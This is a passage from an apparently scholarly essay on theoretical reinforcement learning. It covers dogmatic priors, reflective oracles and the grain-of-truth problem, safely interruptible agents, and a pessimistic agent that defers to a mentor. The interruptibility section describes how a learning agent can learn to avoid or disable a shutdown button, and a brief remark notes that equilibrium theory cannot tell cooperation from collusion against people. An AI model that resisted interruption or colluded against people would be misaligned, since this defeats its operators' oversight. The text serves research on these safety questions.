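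Leike and Hutter stress that the problem affects Bayesian reinforcement learning in general, not just AIXI. They note one important exception. A Bayesian agent's value does converge to the best achievable if the agent can always return to any situation, the current situation contains all the relevant information, and the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes. Bad early choices then do no permanent damage, and the agent has more and more time to benefit from exploring.

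### Exploration and its cost

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior, with the aim of achieving asymptotic optimality in every environment in the class. Definitions of asymptotic optimality differ in how the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value must shrink to zero. The table compares these definitions with the standards that AIXI met.

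| Standard | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy meets it |
| Maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence | Highest average value under the prior | Depends on the UTM |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall goes to 0 with probability 1 | Impossible for deterministic policies |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The shortfall, averaged over time, goes to 0 with probability 1 | BayesExp meets it under some conditions |
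| Asymptotic optimality in mean | The expected shortfall goes to 0 | Thompson sampling meets it |

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter proved that the strong version of asymptotic optimality is impossible and showed that the weak version is sometimes achievable. Lattimore later designed BayesExp, which combines AIXI with a knowledge-seeking agent. When BayesExp expects to learn more than a threshold amount, it explores for a period. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one step and checks again. The threshold shrinks over time, so BayesExp never stops exploring for good.

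BayesExp would eventually test the dogma, but it would also test real threats. Leike and Hutter object that it has to take actions it knows are very likely to be "extremely costly or dangerous".

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing among uncertain options, explores differently. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, a 2016 UAI paper by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, adapted it to agents like AIXI. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were certainly the true one, and then draws again. The effective horizon is long enough to include nearly all of the remaining discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, 99% of the weight falls within the next 44 steps.

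An agent with the dogmatic prior would draw ν about 99 times in 100 and follow the dogma. The chance that it would draw another environment at least once in 500 draws is over 99%. If the best policy for that environment departs from the dogma, the agent follows that policy and finds out whether the threat is real.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent occasionally follows a policy that is best for it. The environments that remain plausible eventually make almost the same predictions about what happens under any of their best policies. A policy that is best in one of them is therefore nearly best in the true one. The theorem does not show how long this takes, and Leike and colleagues think a general rate of convergence is probably impossible.

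The agent may also keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can always earn 1/2 per step, but a path to a higher reward might open at an unknown time. The path never opens in the true environment, but the agent cannot rule out that it will, so it has to keep checking. With a discount of 0.9, each check leaves it with a value of at most 0.405 when 0.45 was available. The agent checks infinitely often, so Thompson sampling does not meet the strong standard.

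Exploration can lose a lot of reward even when it is safe. Suppose there are 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 pulls, an ordinary Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and earns 1 less in total than it would have earned from the best one. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other machines before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50.

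Traps are a more serious problem. If ν is true, the first departure leaves the agent with a reward of 0 forever. The agent is then asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Leike and colleagues warn that their standard gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. An asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore all of them, since any trap might contain "hidden treasure".

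A stronger guarantee holds in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Under some conditions on the discount, the agent's average loss per step compared with the best policy goes to 0. This guarantee does not cover irreversible accidents, which matter most for safety. Later work addresses them by letting the agent defer to a mentor.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether exploration is the right remedy. One suggested a learning phase in which operators override the agent's controls and make it try different actions. Another replied that some bad beliefs would survive any such phase. For example, the agent might believe that wonderful things will happen if someone blows up the sun, and no operator would let it test that. This commenter wanted a better prior, which would lead the agent to explore as much as people consider reasonable. Suppose an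 experiment would decide between two theories of physics but destroy the universe if one of them is true. Whether to run it depends on how likely that theory is, so no fixed rate of exploration can be right for every prior.

This is a strong objection to relying on exploration alone, but it does not provide a better prior. The commenter acknowledged that a learning phase would be useful if someone found priors that reliably become good after enough exploration, but knew of no such proposal.

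### Is it safety theory?

Leike and Hutter did not present the COLT paper as safety research. Their abstract in the proceedings introduces the choice of UTM as an open question in algorithmic information theory and concludes that the results undermine AIXI's optimality properties. It does not mention safety, and neither does the nearly identical abstract of Leike's talk at the conference. The keywords in the version posted online in October 2015 are all about AIXI, reinforcement learning, UTMs and optimality. The discussion ends with the question of what makes a good optimality criterion for a generally intelligent agent.

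The best argument for counting the theorem as a safety result is that it describes a failure safety researchers worry about. The designers give an agent a prior that meets the formal requirements, and the agent then ignores better options indefinitely. It may predict its own rewards perfectly, so its experience may not reveal the problem. Punishment changes its behavior only by pushing its expected reward below a threshold, ε, close to zero. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that if ε is small enough, an occasional accidental reward, perhaps from a cosmic ray hitting the hardware, might keep the agent following its dogma.

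Later publications also placed this kind of theory within safety research. In his thesis, which includes the result, Leike argues that a formal theory of strong AI is essential for reducing the risks of AI and says that his work lays some of the groundwork. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) lists "Universal Algorithmic Intelligence" among the foundations of the field.

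In the COLT paper, however, the failure is that the agent earns too little reward. Leike and Hutter present this as a problem for the theory of optimality, not as a danger to people or a conflict with the agent's designers. Even in the thesis, Leike's list of safety topics that build on general reinforcement learning includes wireheading, self-modification, interruptibility and memory manipulation, but not bad priors.

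The argument against counting the COLT paper as a safety result is therefore stronger. The paper fails the test for safety content, so its acceptance shows only that COLT was willing to publish theory about an agent that no machine could run. The UAI paper on Thompson sampling has the same limitation. Its warning about traps is relevant to safety, but its stated subject is optimal learning.

Later researchers have mostly used the result as a fact about learning. Leike's thesis uses dogmatic priors to explain why Bayesian agents playing against one another may never reach an equilibrium. In a 2025 paper on multi-agent learning, Meulemans and colleagues cite the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI never comes to act optimally, and they recommend Thompson sampling to reduce the problem.

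## The grain-of-truth problem: the 2016 UAI result

A Bayesian agent learns to predict the agents around it if its prior gives positive probability to the policies they follow. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet when all the agents are Bayesian, because each agent's best policy depends on its beliefs about the others, who are also reasoning about it. AIXI does not meet it, because a world containing a second AIXI is outside the class of environments that AIXI considers. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, UAI 2016) constructs a class that includes every computable environment and also environments containing agents that reason about the whole class.

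### Rational learning in repeated games

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the condition in 1993, in a theorem about players who repeat the same game forever. They proved that if all players maximize their expected reward and their beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing policy while the others keep theirs. Players must see one another's moves and know their own payoffs, but they don't need to know anyone else's.

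The theorem does not show which beliefs would meet the condition. Players who were all certain of the policies in some Nash equilibrium would meet it, but they would have nothing to learn. The class of all policies is too large, because no prior can give positive weight to each of uncountably many policies. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class between these extremes, such that an agent with a prior over the class has an optimal policy in it.

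Small classes of this kind exist for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents each earn 0.6 in a round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 1 and the other earns 0. In an example from Leike and colleagues, each policy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The exception is one policy that has no set round and defects only after the opponent does.

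With a discount of 0.9, an agent that expects its opponent to start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, and that policy is also in the class. An agent unsure when its opponent will defect cooperates until it considers defection likely enough, then defects forever, so its policy is in the class too. Two such agents reach an equilibrium in which they either cooperate forever or eventually defect forever.

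Adding the policy tit-for-tat to the class destroys this property. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose one agent has defected and its opponent has responded in kind, so both are now defecting. A single cooperative move would restore cooperation if the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, but under any other policy in the class, the opponent will never cooperate again.

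Defecting forever is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the agent. A cooperative move earns nothing in its own round, but the later rounds are worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 against tit-for-tat and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 against the other policies. The agent should therefore try cooperating if it gives tit-for-tat a probability above about 5.6%. But no policy in the enlarged class does this, because tit-for-tat keeps defecting until its opponent stops, so the agent's best policy is now one that its opponent considers impossible.

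Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing policy does not solve the problem. If the second agent starts to treat the first agent's best policy as possible, its own best policy may change to one that the first agent has not considered. Adding that policy to those the first agent considers may change the first agent's best policy again, and so on. A solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class of policies that already contains the optimal policies of agents with beliefs over that class.

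### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that some reasonable requirements conflict. His results apply to repeated games such as matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a penny. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. For such games, no class of policies has all four of these properties:

- Learnability: each agent learns to predict the other's actions.
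- Caution and symmetry: the class still contains a policy after a simple change, such as renaming the actions.
- Purity: for every policy that randomizes, the class contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the randomizing policy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each agent always has a nearly best response in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young published a different objection in 2001. A rational agent randomizes in matching pennies only if it expects the same reward from heads and tails. Small random changes to the payoffs, drawn from a continuous distribution, make the probability of an exact tie zero, so the agents will not randomize. Either they fail to predict each other, or they fail to exploit an opponent whose next move they know.

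These results made Kalai and Lehrer's condition look hard or even impossible to meet for any rich class. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years to find the first nontrivial class that met it.

### An oracle for questions about itself

A halting oracle would let an agent predict any ordinary program, but it would not help two such agents predict each other. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) pointed out in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that a halting oracle only handles programs that cannot consult one. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

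Each question consists of a program T, an input and a probability p. Roughly, it asks whether T will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The program can flip coins and may never produce an output, so the exact definition has two conditions:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

If neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

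This freedom to answer at random prevents a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, which is also the probability that the program outputs 0. If q were above 1/2, the program would be more likely to output 0, so the oracle would always have to answer 0, and q would be 0. Likewise, if q were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 1, and q would be 1. The only consistent value is q = 1/2, where the oracle answers at random and both outputs are equally likely.

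The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for every p below 0.3 and 0 for every p above 0.5, but it can give either answer in between. An agent can query different values of p to find where the answers change, perhaps at 0.4, and use that value as the probability of a 1. The probability of a 0 is then 0.6. Every program therefore gets a proper probability distribution, even if nobody can tell whether the program stops.

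Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use reflective oracles to decide in general which programs halt, because the oracles' random answers hide too much information.

### A class that contains its own best responders

The first step of the 2016 solution is a proof that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. An earlier proof used the axiom of choice to show that reflective oracles exist, but it gave no way to approximate one.

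The new proof describes a search that lists all possible questions in a fixed order. At stage k, the search fills in a table with answers to the first k questions, each a probability rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and checks whether any answer already violates the definition. If none does, the search adds another question and uses finer probabilities. If no extended table passes the check, it goes back and changes an earlier answer.

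Each stage has finitely many tables, and rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle always gives a table that passes. The search therefore returns to each stage only finitely many times, and its tables converge to a reflective oracle. As with any limit-computable quantity, nobody can tell when the search has finished revising a particular stage.

The second step defines the class of environments as all those that a program with access to the oracle can generate, with the oracle filling in the missing probabilities for programs that never stop. Such a program can also generate a universal mixture over the whole class, so the mixture also belongs to the class.

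The third step shows that the oracle makes optimal policies computable. Suppose an agent has two actions, α and β, with values V(α) and V(β). It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · [1 + V(α) − V(β)]

and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way, but both actions are then equally good. Exact AIXI is so hard to compute because no finite calculation can establish a tie, and here the agent doesn't need to establish one. The resulting policy may randomize when there is a tie. Deterministic optimal policies also exist, but a program with the oracle typically cannot compute them.

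Together, these steps solve the problem. A Bayesian agent with a prior over the class can compute its optimal policy using the oracle. A computable game with several such agents is therefore an environment in the class, and each agent assigns it positive probability. Leike and colleagues prove this for every lower semicomputable prior that gives weight to the whole class.

### How the solution avoids the impossibility results

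Wyeth and colleagues explain that the new class meets three of Nachbar's requirements but not purity. The class contains a policy that, at step t, queries the oracle for what the program in position t on a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so one in position 17, for example, chooses a different action from this policy at step 17. No deterministic policy in the class can therefore always choose actions that this policy might take.

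Foster and Young's objection does not apply because their random changes to the payoffs would almost certainly be numbers no program can compute. The class contains only countably many environments, and a continuous distribution assigns probability zero to any countable set. Their theorem can therefore hold for almost all payoffs and still fail for every payoff a program could generate. Restricting payoffs to computable numbers seems mild if a computer calculates the rewards.

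Wyeth and colleagues add that exact ties can occur in the new class, even though they seem unlikely. An agent's beliefs include programs that sometimes never stop, and the oracle can complete their probabilities so that both sides of the coin have exactly equal value.

### Two Bayesians playing matching pennies

A grain of truth is not enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues show this with two agents that play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that there is another player. Each agent's dogmatic prior makes the agent expect zero reward forever if it departs from a given policy.

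The first agent's dogma is to show α, α, β and repeat, and the second's is always to show α. The coins match in two rounds out of three, so the first agent's average reward is 2/3 and the second's is 1/3. If each agent departs from its dogma only when it expects that policy to earn less than 0.01, neither ever will.

The first agent could win every round by always showing α, and the second could win every round by repeating β, β, α. Neither discovers this, so they never approach the equilibrium, in which both choose at random and win half the time. Each agent gives positive probability to its true environment, including the other agent's policy, and learns to predict its own rewards correctly.

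The main convergence theorem applies to agents that are asymptotically optimal in mean instead of Bayesian agents. For such an agent, the expected gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. An agent plays an ε-best response if it could gain less than ε by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The theorem says that, for every ε above zero, the probability that each agent plays an ε-best response approaches 1.

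The proof is short once the class is available. From one agent's point of view, the game and the other agents form a single environment, which belongs to the class. The agent's expected shortfall in that environment therefore goes to zero, and a small expected shortfall makes a large actual shortfall unlikely. For example, if the expected shortfall is 0.001, the probability of a shortfall of at least 0.1 is at most 1%.

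Thompson sampling meets the theorem's requirement because it keeps testing environments the agent considers unlikely. Leike and colleagues conclude that some limit-computable policies converge in this way in every computable multi-agent environment, even if no agent knows the rules.

This kind of equilibrium doesn't require agents to respond well in situations that never arise, because they have no chance to learn about them. An agent that has fallen into a trap also counts as playing a best response if no policy could get it out. The theorem doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the group either, since defecting forever is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

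### A game theory paper from a safety organization

Taylor and Fallenstein worked at MIRI when the paper appeared. Leike listed the Australian National University as his affiliation, while MIRI's *New paper* (2016) introduced him as a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center in Oxford. Despite these connections, the paper is not framed as safety work. Its keywords include reinforcement learning, game theory, Nash equilibrium and AIXI, but not safety. The introduction starts with several learning agents in a shared environment, moves on to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, and gives a small dictionary for translating between reinforcement learning and game theory.

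MIRI described the paper in similar terms. In its announcement, it called the grain-of-truth problem a "longstanding open problem in game theory", and it told its newsletter readers that the paper gave the first general reduction of game-theoretic reasoning to expected utility maximization.

The paper fails the earlier test for safety content. The agents in the matching pennies example earn less than they could, but they do nothing a designer would consider dangerous. We can infer from the paper's acceptance that UAI was willing to publish theory about uncomputable agents by researchers at a safety organization, but not that its reviewers were interested in safety.

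The 2015 AGI conference paper by Fallenstein and colleagues is closer to MIRI's own research program. Its abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015), begins with the problem that a real agent cannot be more powerful than the world that contains it. In the conference talk, Fallenstein and colleagues asked what it means to learn optimally in the real world. They called it a fundamental flaw that Solomonoff induction and AIXI cannot represent systems as powerful as themselves.

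The talk explained how reflective oracles let a predictor handle an environment that always outputs the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. An ordinary predictor could never predict this environment correctly, but the reflective version learns to give each bit a probability of 1/2. The talk also introduced a reflective version of AIXI and claimed that several such agents would roughly play a Nash equilibrium once they learned that they shared a world.

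In the UAI paper, Leike and colleagues proved that optimal policies are computable with the oracle, a claim that, by their account, had appeared without proof in the AGI paper. They also showed that a suitable oracle is limit-computable and added the theorem about agents that don't know the game.

Neither the abstract of the AGI paper nor the talk mentions safety. The talk comes closest when it describes the research as a step toward a theory of "very intelligent systems reasoning about very intelligent systems". Leike and colleagues left even this motivation out of the UAI paper and instead presented a solution to a problem that game theorists had recognized since 1993 and that Hutter had included in his 2009 list of open problems. This probably made it easier for reviewers to see the value of the result, but we can't check that without the reviews.

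### How far limit-computability answers the charge of intractability

Leike and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that their results are "purely theoretical", but add that computers can approximate them arbitrarily closely. Someone could run the search for a reflective oracle, stop it at any time, and let the agents use the latest table it produced.

This is better than what theorists have shown for AIXI. Leike and Hutter obtained a limit-computable version of AIXI only by letting it take slightly suboptimal actions, while the reflective agent can be exactly optimal in its own class. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly for this reason. The same paper describes unlimited computation as a serious remaining limitation. An agent with unlimited computation has no obvious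 reason to build a faster version of itself, and the paper notes that it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

The search is too slow to be practical. At stage 3, each of three answers can take nine values, so there are 9³ = 729 possible tables. At stage 10, each of ten answers can take 1,025 values, so there are 1,025¹⁰, or about 10³⁰. The search does not have to try them all, but a table that passes at stage 10 has been checked against only ten steps of each program.

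Limit-computability therefore answers the objection that these agents could not be approximated even in principle. The theory remains intractable, so the objection that no real machine could run them still applies. Leike and colleagues say that practical approaches could be derived from their result and mention that reflective oracles had already been applied to one-shot games, but that application was also theoretical.

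Agents also have to share an oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a road without rules. Both driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is both driving on the right. A shared oracle can select one of these, but if the drivers had different oracles, one could expect left and the other right. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that people share an oracle. They speculate that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind. Separate AI developers who each approximated an oracle would face the same difficulty, because reflective oracles are not unique.

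### The extended version of 2025

Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor published an extended version of the UAI paper and revised that version in August 2025. They say the 2016 paper focused on unknown games, and so did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which Bayesian agents know the game but not one another's policies.

The extended paper constructs the missing policy, one that can represent an agent's beliefs about its opponent. This policy belongs to the class and gives positive weight to every policy in it. If each agent uses it as its belief about the others, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. Leike and colleagues had also written that all the agents must know the others are Bayesian, but the extended paper shows that this is unnecessary.

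Agents that know they are playing matching pennies therefore behave very differently from the two dogmatic agents. If they care mainly about the next round, they eventually come close to showing each side half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because a Bayesian agent never needs to randomize to maximize its expected reward. They don't claim that such an agent should play an equilibrium from the start. For example, an agent whose opponent has usually chosen rock in rock-paper-scissors should choose paper. The table shows how the results depend on what the agents know.

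| What the agents know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and one another's policies | Optimally | A Nash equilibrium from the start |
| A repeated game, but not the policies | Optimally, with a prior over the whole class | Play comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Neither | Optimally, with a dogmatic prior | They may never reach an equilibrium |
| Neither | By Thompson sampling | The probability of an ε-best response approaches 1 |

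The extended version also deals with a problem in Thompson sampling. The usual weights, 2^(−K), add up to less than 1, so an agent that draws an environment at random may draw none and have no policy to follow. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require weights that add up to exactly 1 and that a program can compute to any precision.

Another addition concerns Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt, Hutter and others proposed in 2023. It is uncertain about its own future behavior and predicts its later actions instead of planning them. The original proposal assumed that the agent's policy belonged to the class of policies it considered possible, but did not provide a class for which this was true, and reflective oracles provide one.

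The extended paper is also framed as game theory, although a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund supported the research. The abstract describes computability theory as "only a conceptual tool" for solving a classic problem, and the conclusion presents the result as a Bayesian justification for the importance of Nash equilibria.

### Agents that include themselves in their predictions

The 2016 agents predict the rest of the world but treat their own choices as separate from it. Meulemans and colleagues' November 2025 framework combines the agent and its environment into a single "universe". The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it can treat its choices as evidence about how similar agents will choose.

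This matters when two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. A conventional agent treats its copy's choice as independent of its own, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's. With the payoffs used earlier, if it assigns probability c to the copy making the same choice, its expected payoff is 0.6c for cooperating and 0.2c + (1 − c) for defecting. Cooperating is better if c is above 1/1.4, or about 71%.

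Meulemans and colleagues argue that a universal prior naturally supports such reasoning. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits. Describing two unrelated agents of this size takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies of one agent takes only the 1,000-bit program and a short instruction to use it twice. The prior therefore gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble one another.

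Embedded Bayesian agents may cooperate where a Nash equilibrium requires them to defect, so Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium. In one of these, the subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given its beliefs about the universe, including how its behavior relates to that of other agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria if their beliefs contain a grain of truth.

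The agents now need a grain of truth about whole universes, including themselves. To provide it, Meulemans and colleagues construct the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same predictor. They offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

Most of the authors work at Google, and their introduction discusses building AI systems that can cooperate, negotiate and function reliably in human society. This is closer to practical AI concerns than the 2016 paper, but the central results are still about what agents predict and which equilibria they reach. The theory also does not distinguish between cooperation that benefits people and collusion against them, because an equilibrium depends only on the agents' own rewards.

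### Prediction with a reflective oracle

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies the 2016 and 2025 constructions to prediction without actions. Without an adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to 1, ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn a pattern as simple as every second bit repeating the one before it, if the other bits follow no computable rule.

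The reflective predictor learns the rule because the class contains hypotheses that use the predictor's own forecasts. One such hypothesis predicts a repetition wherever the rule applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. This hypothesis and the predictor differ only on the repeated bits, and the predictor's total disadvantage is at most the length of the rule's description plus a constant. If that limit is 100 bits, the predictor can give the correct repetition a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, however long the sequence continues.

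## Uncomputable agents in papers with a stated safety aim at UAI and COLT

The 2015 COLT paper on bad priors and the 2016 UAI paper on the grain of truth both concern uncomputable agents, but neither was presented as safety research. UAI also accepted a paper with a clear safety aim in 2016, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which studies how to stop a learning agent without teaching it to avoid being stopped. It describes a person who presses a "big red button" when an agent starts to do something harmful. If the agent expected reward from what it was doing, it may learn to disable the button. In 2020, COLT accepted a paper with an equally clear safety aim, about an agent that plans for the worst case.

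### Interruptions as part of the agent

In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time the robot needs to go outside, the rain lowers the average reward for carrying from 1 to 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, even though its reward function correctly describes what the designers want.

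Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. During an interruption, the agent follows a policy σ that the designers have chosen, such as standing still. At other times it follows its own policy π. After a history h, the probability that it takes action a is

θ · I(h) · σ(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h).

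I(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the history calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed the button. θ is the probability that the agent then obeys, and it must approach 1 over time. It has to start below 1 because an agent that always stopped in the same situation could never learn what would have happened next.

The definition of safe interruptibility compares a policy π with the best possible policy from the same point in a history shaped by interruptions, assuming that no more interruptions will happen. The policy π is safely interruptible if its value from that point on approaches the best achievable value as the point moves later in time. For every choice of I and σ, this must hold for some schedule in which θ approaches 1. In the strong version the gap between the two values goes to 0, and in the weak version only its average over time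 does.

An agent that takes future interruptions into account can fail this test. In one small environment, the agent earns 0.9 per step if it stays in state 1. It can instead earn 1 by moving to state 2, where it can earn 1 again, but where an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. With a discount of 0.5, the second route is worth 2 in total without interruptions, and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half of the time, the second route is worth at most

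1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75.

The agent then stays in state 1 forever. It has learned to avoid the button, and it loses 0.2 compared with the best policy for a world without interruptions.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard learning algorithms that ordinary computers can run. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, which earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, they move the estimate toward a target:

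- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose both algorithms have found the correct values for the small environment. Q-learning's target for moving to state 2 is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, even if an interruption follows, because the best action in state 2 is still worth 2. The forced action is worth only 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so after an interruption Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Staying in state 1 is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. If interruptions are frequent, Sarsa will learn to stay in state 1.

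Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense and that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. They make a small change to Sarsa so that it calculates its target using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action that the interruption forced. This modified version, "Safe Sarsa", has the same guarantee as Q-learning.

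The guarantee requires a finite number of states, a way to get from any state to any other, and enough exploration to try every action in every state infinitely often. One schedule that allows this much exploration sets θ to 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c is a constant of at most 1. If c is 1, the agent obeys 99% of the time after 10,000 visits to a state.

### An uncomputable agent with a red button

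For Orseau and Armstrong, a "more interesting question" was whether safe interruptibility is possible without such strong assumptions about the environment. They rejected AIXI because it is not asymptotically optimal even when nobody interrupts it, and instead used an agent that Lattimore and Hutter had designed in 2011. From a list of all computable deterministic environments, this agent picks the first one that fits everything it has observed and follows the best policy for that environment. Occasionally it acts at random for a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of its age.

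They prove that this uncomputable agent, with minor changes, is safely interruptible in the weak sense in every computable deterministic environment. Because θ stays below 1, the agent completes infinitely many long stretches of random exploration without interruption. If its current model of the environment is wrong in a way that reduces its reward, one of these stretches will eventually expose the error. Exploration also becomes too rare to affect the long-run average.

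The drawback is that the button becomes reliable very slowly. In the theorem, θ, the probability that the agent obeys the button, is 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t. If the logarithm is natural, θ is about 93% after a million steps and takes more than 10⁴³ steps to reach 99%. Lattimore and Hutter's original agent explored less often and would have required an even slower schedule, reaching about 62% after a million steps. The proof shows that the theorem's schedule is slow enough but doesn't rule out faster ones, which Orseau and Armstrong leave as an open question.

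The theorem also doesn't cover what the agent does before somebody presses the button. It doesn't help designers who discover that the reward function is wrong, because it assumes that the reward function is right. An agent that expects never to be interrupted again will not prepare for interruptions, even if its operators switch it off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night and want it to leave its work in a safe state first. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

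### A paper with a tractable half

This paper easily meets the test for safety content. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) described it as research on "error-tolerant agent designs". Armstrong's employer, the Future of Humanity Institute, announced it as a collaboration to make AI safer. The institute also called UAI one of the most prestigious conferences in machine learning, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

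It is harder to tell how much the uncomputable agent contributed to the paper's acceptance. The abstract mentions it, and the proof about it is the longest in the paper. But the introduction lists three main contributions, ending with the analysis of Q-learning and Sarsa, and only then mentions the uncomputable agent, as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down.

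The reviewers accepted a paper whose abstract mentions a theorem about an uncomputable agent, so uncomputability at least did not disqualify it. A defender of the tractability claim could argue that they accepted it for its results on Q-learning, and nobody can rule this out without the reviews. However, those results depend on a definition that Orseau and Armstrong wrote for agents in arbitrary computable environments, which is the setting of AIXI, and Q-learning is a special case.

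The paper is good evidence against the claim taken literally, but it is compatible with a weaker claim, that uncomputable safety theory is easier to publish alongside an algorithm people already use. The 2020 COLT paper is a better test of this weaker claim because it has no such algorithm.

### The pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) ask how an agent can avoid accidents that its designers cannot describe in advance. Like AIXI, their agent is Bayesian and considers many world-models. It selects the most probable models, in order, until their total weight exceeds a threshold β, instead of averaging over all of them. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across the selected models.

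Suppose models A, B and C have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent can choose among three plans. The last three columns of the table give each plan's worst-case value at different thresholds.

| Plan | Model A | Model B | Model C | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

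If β is 0.5, model A is enough, and the agent chooses the bold plan. If β is 0.8, the agent also needs model B, and it chooses the moderate plan. If β is 0.9, the weights of A and B add up to exactly 0.9, which does not exceed the threshold, so the agent has to add C and chooses the familiar plan. An agent that averaged over the models would choose the moderate plan, which has an expected value of 0.69.

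A pessimist has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give the agent a mentor, which can be a person or a program that the designers trust. At each step, the agent randomly samples a world-model and a guess about the mentor's policy from its current beliefs, then calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0.

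In the example with β = 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5. Suppose the random draw gives an estimate of 0.9 for the mentor's value, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The agent defers if the amount is below 0.4, which has a probability of 20%.

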